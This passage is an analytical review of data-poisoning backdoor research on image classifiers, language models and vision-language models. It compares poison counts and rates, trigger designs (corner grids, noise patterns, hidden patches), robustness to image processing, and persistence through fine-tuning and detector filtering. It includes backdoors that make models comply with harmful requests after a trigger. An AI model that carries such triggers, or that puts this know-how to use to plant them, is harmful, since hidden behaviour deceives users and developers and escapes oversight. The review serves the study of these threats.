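The share of poisoned images in a dataset is the number of poisoned images per class divided by the total number of images per class, so the number of classes cancels out. A larger dataset needs a smaller share of poison if it has more images per class, or if each class needs fewer poisoned images when there are more classes.

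The experiments didn't test the effect of more images per class. The datasets with 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 classes had about 1,280, 1,510, 1,380 and 1,300 images per class, so n hardly changed. m didn't appear to fall either, since two poisoned images per class gave 80% success with 1,000 classes and 47% with 6,000, though the models also differed. The prediction might still hold for a dataset with many more images of the same classes, but the results suggest the opposite for a dataset with more classes.

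Some evidence on the effect of more clean data comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), giving the larger ones more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

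The same pattern held when an existing model was trained further to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when a model was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In all these tests, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

If image classifiers behave the same way, m would stay about constant as n grows and the required share would fall, as Schneider and colleagues expect. But each of these language models had only one trigger and one behaviour, so we can't infer from the results how the number of poisoned examples grows with the number of targets. If 1,000 behaviours each needed their own 250 documents, an attacker would need 250,000 in total. At the average length of the poisoned documents, that is about 0.16% of the largest model's training text, the same share as in the smallest Schneider attack.

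The real number could be lower if the triggers reinforced each other, or higher if they interfered. A model with one trigger only has to recognise it, but a model with 1,000 also has to tell them apart and respond differently to each. Souly and colleagues checked that their models ignored phrases that resembled the trigger, which is a much easier version of telling triggers apart.

The counts aren't directly comparable with those for images, either. The image classifiers trained on each poisoned picture up to 90 times, but the language models in the main experiment apparently trained on each poisoned document only once.

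### Surrogates, training and image processing

Public surrogates are easy to find, but an attacker who poisons web data doesn't know which architecture a future victim will choose. This matters most for attacks that compute noise from the surrogate, such as IU, which fell to 5.1% on a vision transformer at the lowest poison rate. The Schneider attack uses the surrogate only to calculate the codes, so it should depend less on how closely the surrogate matches the victim's model.

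The condition that the victim trains from scratch excludes the common practice of fine-tuning a public model. Schneider and colleagues leave open how well their attack would work if the fine-tuning data were poisoned, and name CLIP and vision transformers as models to test.

If the attacker instead poisons the original model's training data, a developer who wants new classes will normally replace the final layer, which links each grid to its class. The feature extractor might still detect the squares, but the attacker would no longer know which output a grid produces. Further training can also weaken a backdoor that stays intact at first. Souly and colleagues found that the language-switching backdoor faded slowly as they continued training on clean text.

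Websites compress and resize uploads, and classifiers often crop their input, so a trigger may change before it reaches the model. Schneider and colleagues cropped and flipped images at random during training, which should make the model somewhat tolerant. However, they don't report success rates for triggers that were cropped or compressed later.

Cropping can cut off part of a grid in the corner. Pictures for an ImageNet model are commonly prepared by shrinking them to 256 pixels and keeping the central 224. If the attacker had stamped five rows of six squares on the 256-pixel version, the crop would remove two rows and two columns, leaving only 12 of the 30 squares. An attacker who knew about the crop could allow for it, but this attacker is assumed not to know the victim's system.

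### MTAttack: several fixed outputs

Two attacks on vision-language models, which write text about pictures, relax some of these conditions. Both poison the fine-tuning data, so the victim doesn't train from scratch. These models often contain a public image encoder, the part that turns a picture into features, and both attacks rely on this. A surrogate can then be very close or identical to the victim's encoder.

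*MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gave one model up to eight triggers, each tied to its own text. The model might describe Elon Musk when a picture carries one trigger and Taylor Swift when the same picture carries another. The attacker fixes these outputs before fine-tuning and needs the victim's actual encoder to design the triggers, but has no control over the fine-tuning.

The triggers are noise patterns that cover the whole picture and change each colour value by at most 24 out of 255. The attacker optimises them together so that pictures with the same trigger have similar features and pictures with different triggers have very different features. During fine-tuning, the model then only has to learn which text goes with each group of pictures.

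The table shows success rates for LLaVA-1.5, one of the three models tested, on pictures from Flickr30K. Blended uses variations of the Hello Kitty pattern, and ReFool uses faint reflections.

| Targets | MTAttack | Blended | ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 95.5% | 68.0% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 48.2% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 92.8% | Not reported |

Most of ReFool's failures came from confusing triggers. With four targets, 50.3% of its outputs contained the text for another trigger, compared with 1.9% for MTAttack. Blended did surprisingly well here, but with four targets on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, it reached only 45.5%, compared with 95.6% for MTAttack.

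These results don't show that adding targets takes little extra poisoned data. Wang and colleagues used 400 poisoned images for a single target but 800 per target for two or more, or 3,200 for four targets and 6,400 for eight. They don't report a poison rate. Even if the clean data included all of Flickr30K, about 31,000 pictures, about 9% of the images in the four-target attack would have been poisoned.

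With four targets, MTAttack's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 was 97.4% after blurring, 95.5% after random cropping and 96.4% after JPEG compression. But the attacker had included the same processing when designing the triggers, and the victim had applied it to all the training images. The tests therefore show only that an attacker can prepare for known processing, which may not include everything a website does to images.

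The backdoor also persisted through further fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack's success rate stayed above 80% after training on twice as much clean data as the attack had used. Deleting the 20% of training samples that a detector ranked most suspicious also barely weakened the attack, leaving its success rate at 96.8% on LLaVA-1.5.

MTAttack shows no transfer between targets, and its design discourages it. The class codes in the Schneider attack share squares so that learning one trigger helps with others, whereas MTAttack pushes its triggers apart to prevent mix-ups. Wang and colleagues did optimise triggers with one set of texts and then reuse them for road signs, harmful instructions and web links, with success rates of 94% to 99%. But they poisoned and fine-tuned a model again for each new set, so this shows that the triggers can be paired with almost any text, not that poison for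 one target helps with another.

### A backdoor with outputs chosen later

In August 2026, Lin, Jin and colleagues, a team unrelated to IU, removed the need to fix the outputs in advance. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* describes their backdoor, which they call "programmable". Each poisoned training sample has a small, unrelated picture in its top left corner and a caption that describes only that picture. For example, a photo of a cliff might have a tiny camel in the corner and a caption about a camel. From many such samples with different small pictures, the model learns a general rule to describe the corner and ignore the rest of the image.

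The attacker can then choose a description after training, find or generate a matching picture, and put a small copy in the corner of any photo. Since anyone could see the small picture, the attacker can replace it with noise or a meaningless-looking patch. A program adjusts the noise or patch until a public encoder gives the photo nearly the same features as it would with the small picture.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 on 3,500 captioned pictures, some of them poisoned, and tested small pictures that were not used in the poisoning. An output counts as a success if a language model scores its similarity to the intended caption at 0.6 or more, where 1 is identical meaning. The table gives the results for Flickr8k photos, along with the success rates on a clean model.

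| Trigger in the corner | Poisoned model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Visible small picture | 92.0% | 43.3% |
| Noise, up to 8 levels | 69.0% | 0.7% |
| Noise, up to 16 levels | 86.0% | 1.7% |
| Meaningless-looking patch | 87.7% | 2.0% |

The clean model also often described the visible picture, so poisoning accounts for only about half of that trigger's success, but for nearly all of the hidden triggers' success. The tests of IU did not include this comparison with a clean model.

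A more realistic test used 200 captions, with a picture generated for each and hidden triggers made from those pictures. The success rate was 89.2% with patches, 83.7% with the stronger noise and 53.7% with the weaker noise. The visible picture also worked on two other models, though less well, with success rates of 75% to 82%.

The attacker controls the gist of the output more than its wording. In one example, the intended caption described a golden retriever with a red collar in front of a house with a picket fence. The model described a medium-sized, light-coloured dog on snow with a building in the distance, and this counted as a success with a score of 0.80. Every target described a scene. Lin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could attach disinformation to an unrelated event, but they didn't test false claims that have no obvious picture.

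The noise triggers depend partly on blurring the corner of the photo before adding the noise. In a test with one target and noise of up to 16 levels, success on new photos was 95.0% with the blur and 64.8% without. Image processing reduced success modestly, from 93.5% to 86.8% after shrinking and padding the photo and to 85.7% after flipping it. The researchers acknowledge that noise triggers are sensitive to such changes and that they had to account for them when optimising the triggers.

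They don't state a poison rate or the number of poisoned samples. In a set of 3,500, even 350 poisoned samples would be 10%, so they haven't shown that the attack works at rates as low as the Schneider attack's. The attacker also has to get the samples into a small fine-tuning set. Souly and colleagues note that such data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, and say that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning the public web.

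The programmable backdoor also works for targets that had no poison of their own. With the visible picture, it succeeded 97.3% of the time for targets used in the poisoning and 92.0% for new ones. By contrast, when Lin and colleagues trained MTAttack on ten candidate targets with one held out, it scored 100% on the targets used in training and 0% on the held-out one.

This goes further than the transfer experiment of Schneider and colleagues, in which every class had at least one poisoned image. But the captioning experiment didn't vary the number of poisoned targets, so it didn't measure how much each one helps the rest. The task is also easier, because the model could already recognise and describe a camel, and the poison only taught it to describe what was in the corner. A classifier doesn't link a grid of black and white squares to any class until it is poisoned, so success with unseen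 captions doesn't show that a classifier could learn the grid for an unpoisoned class.
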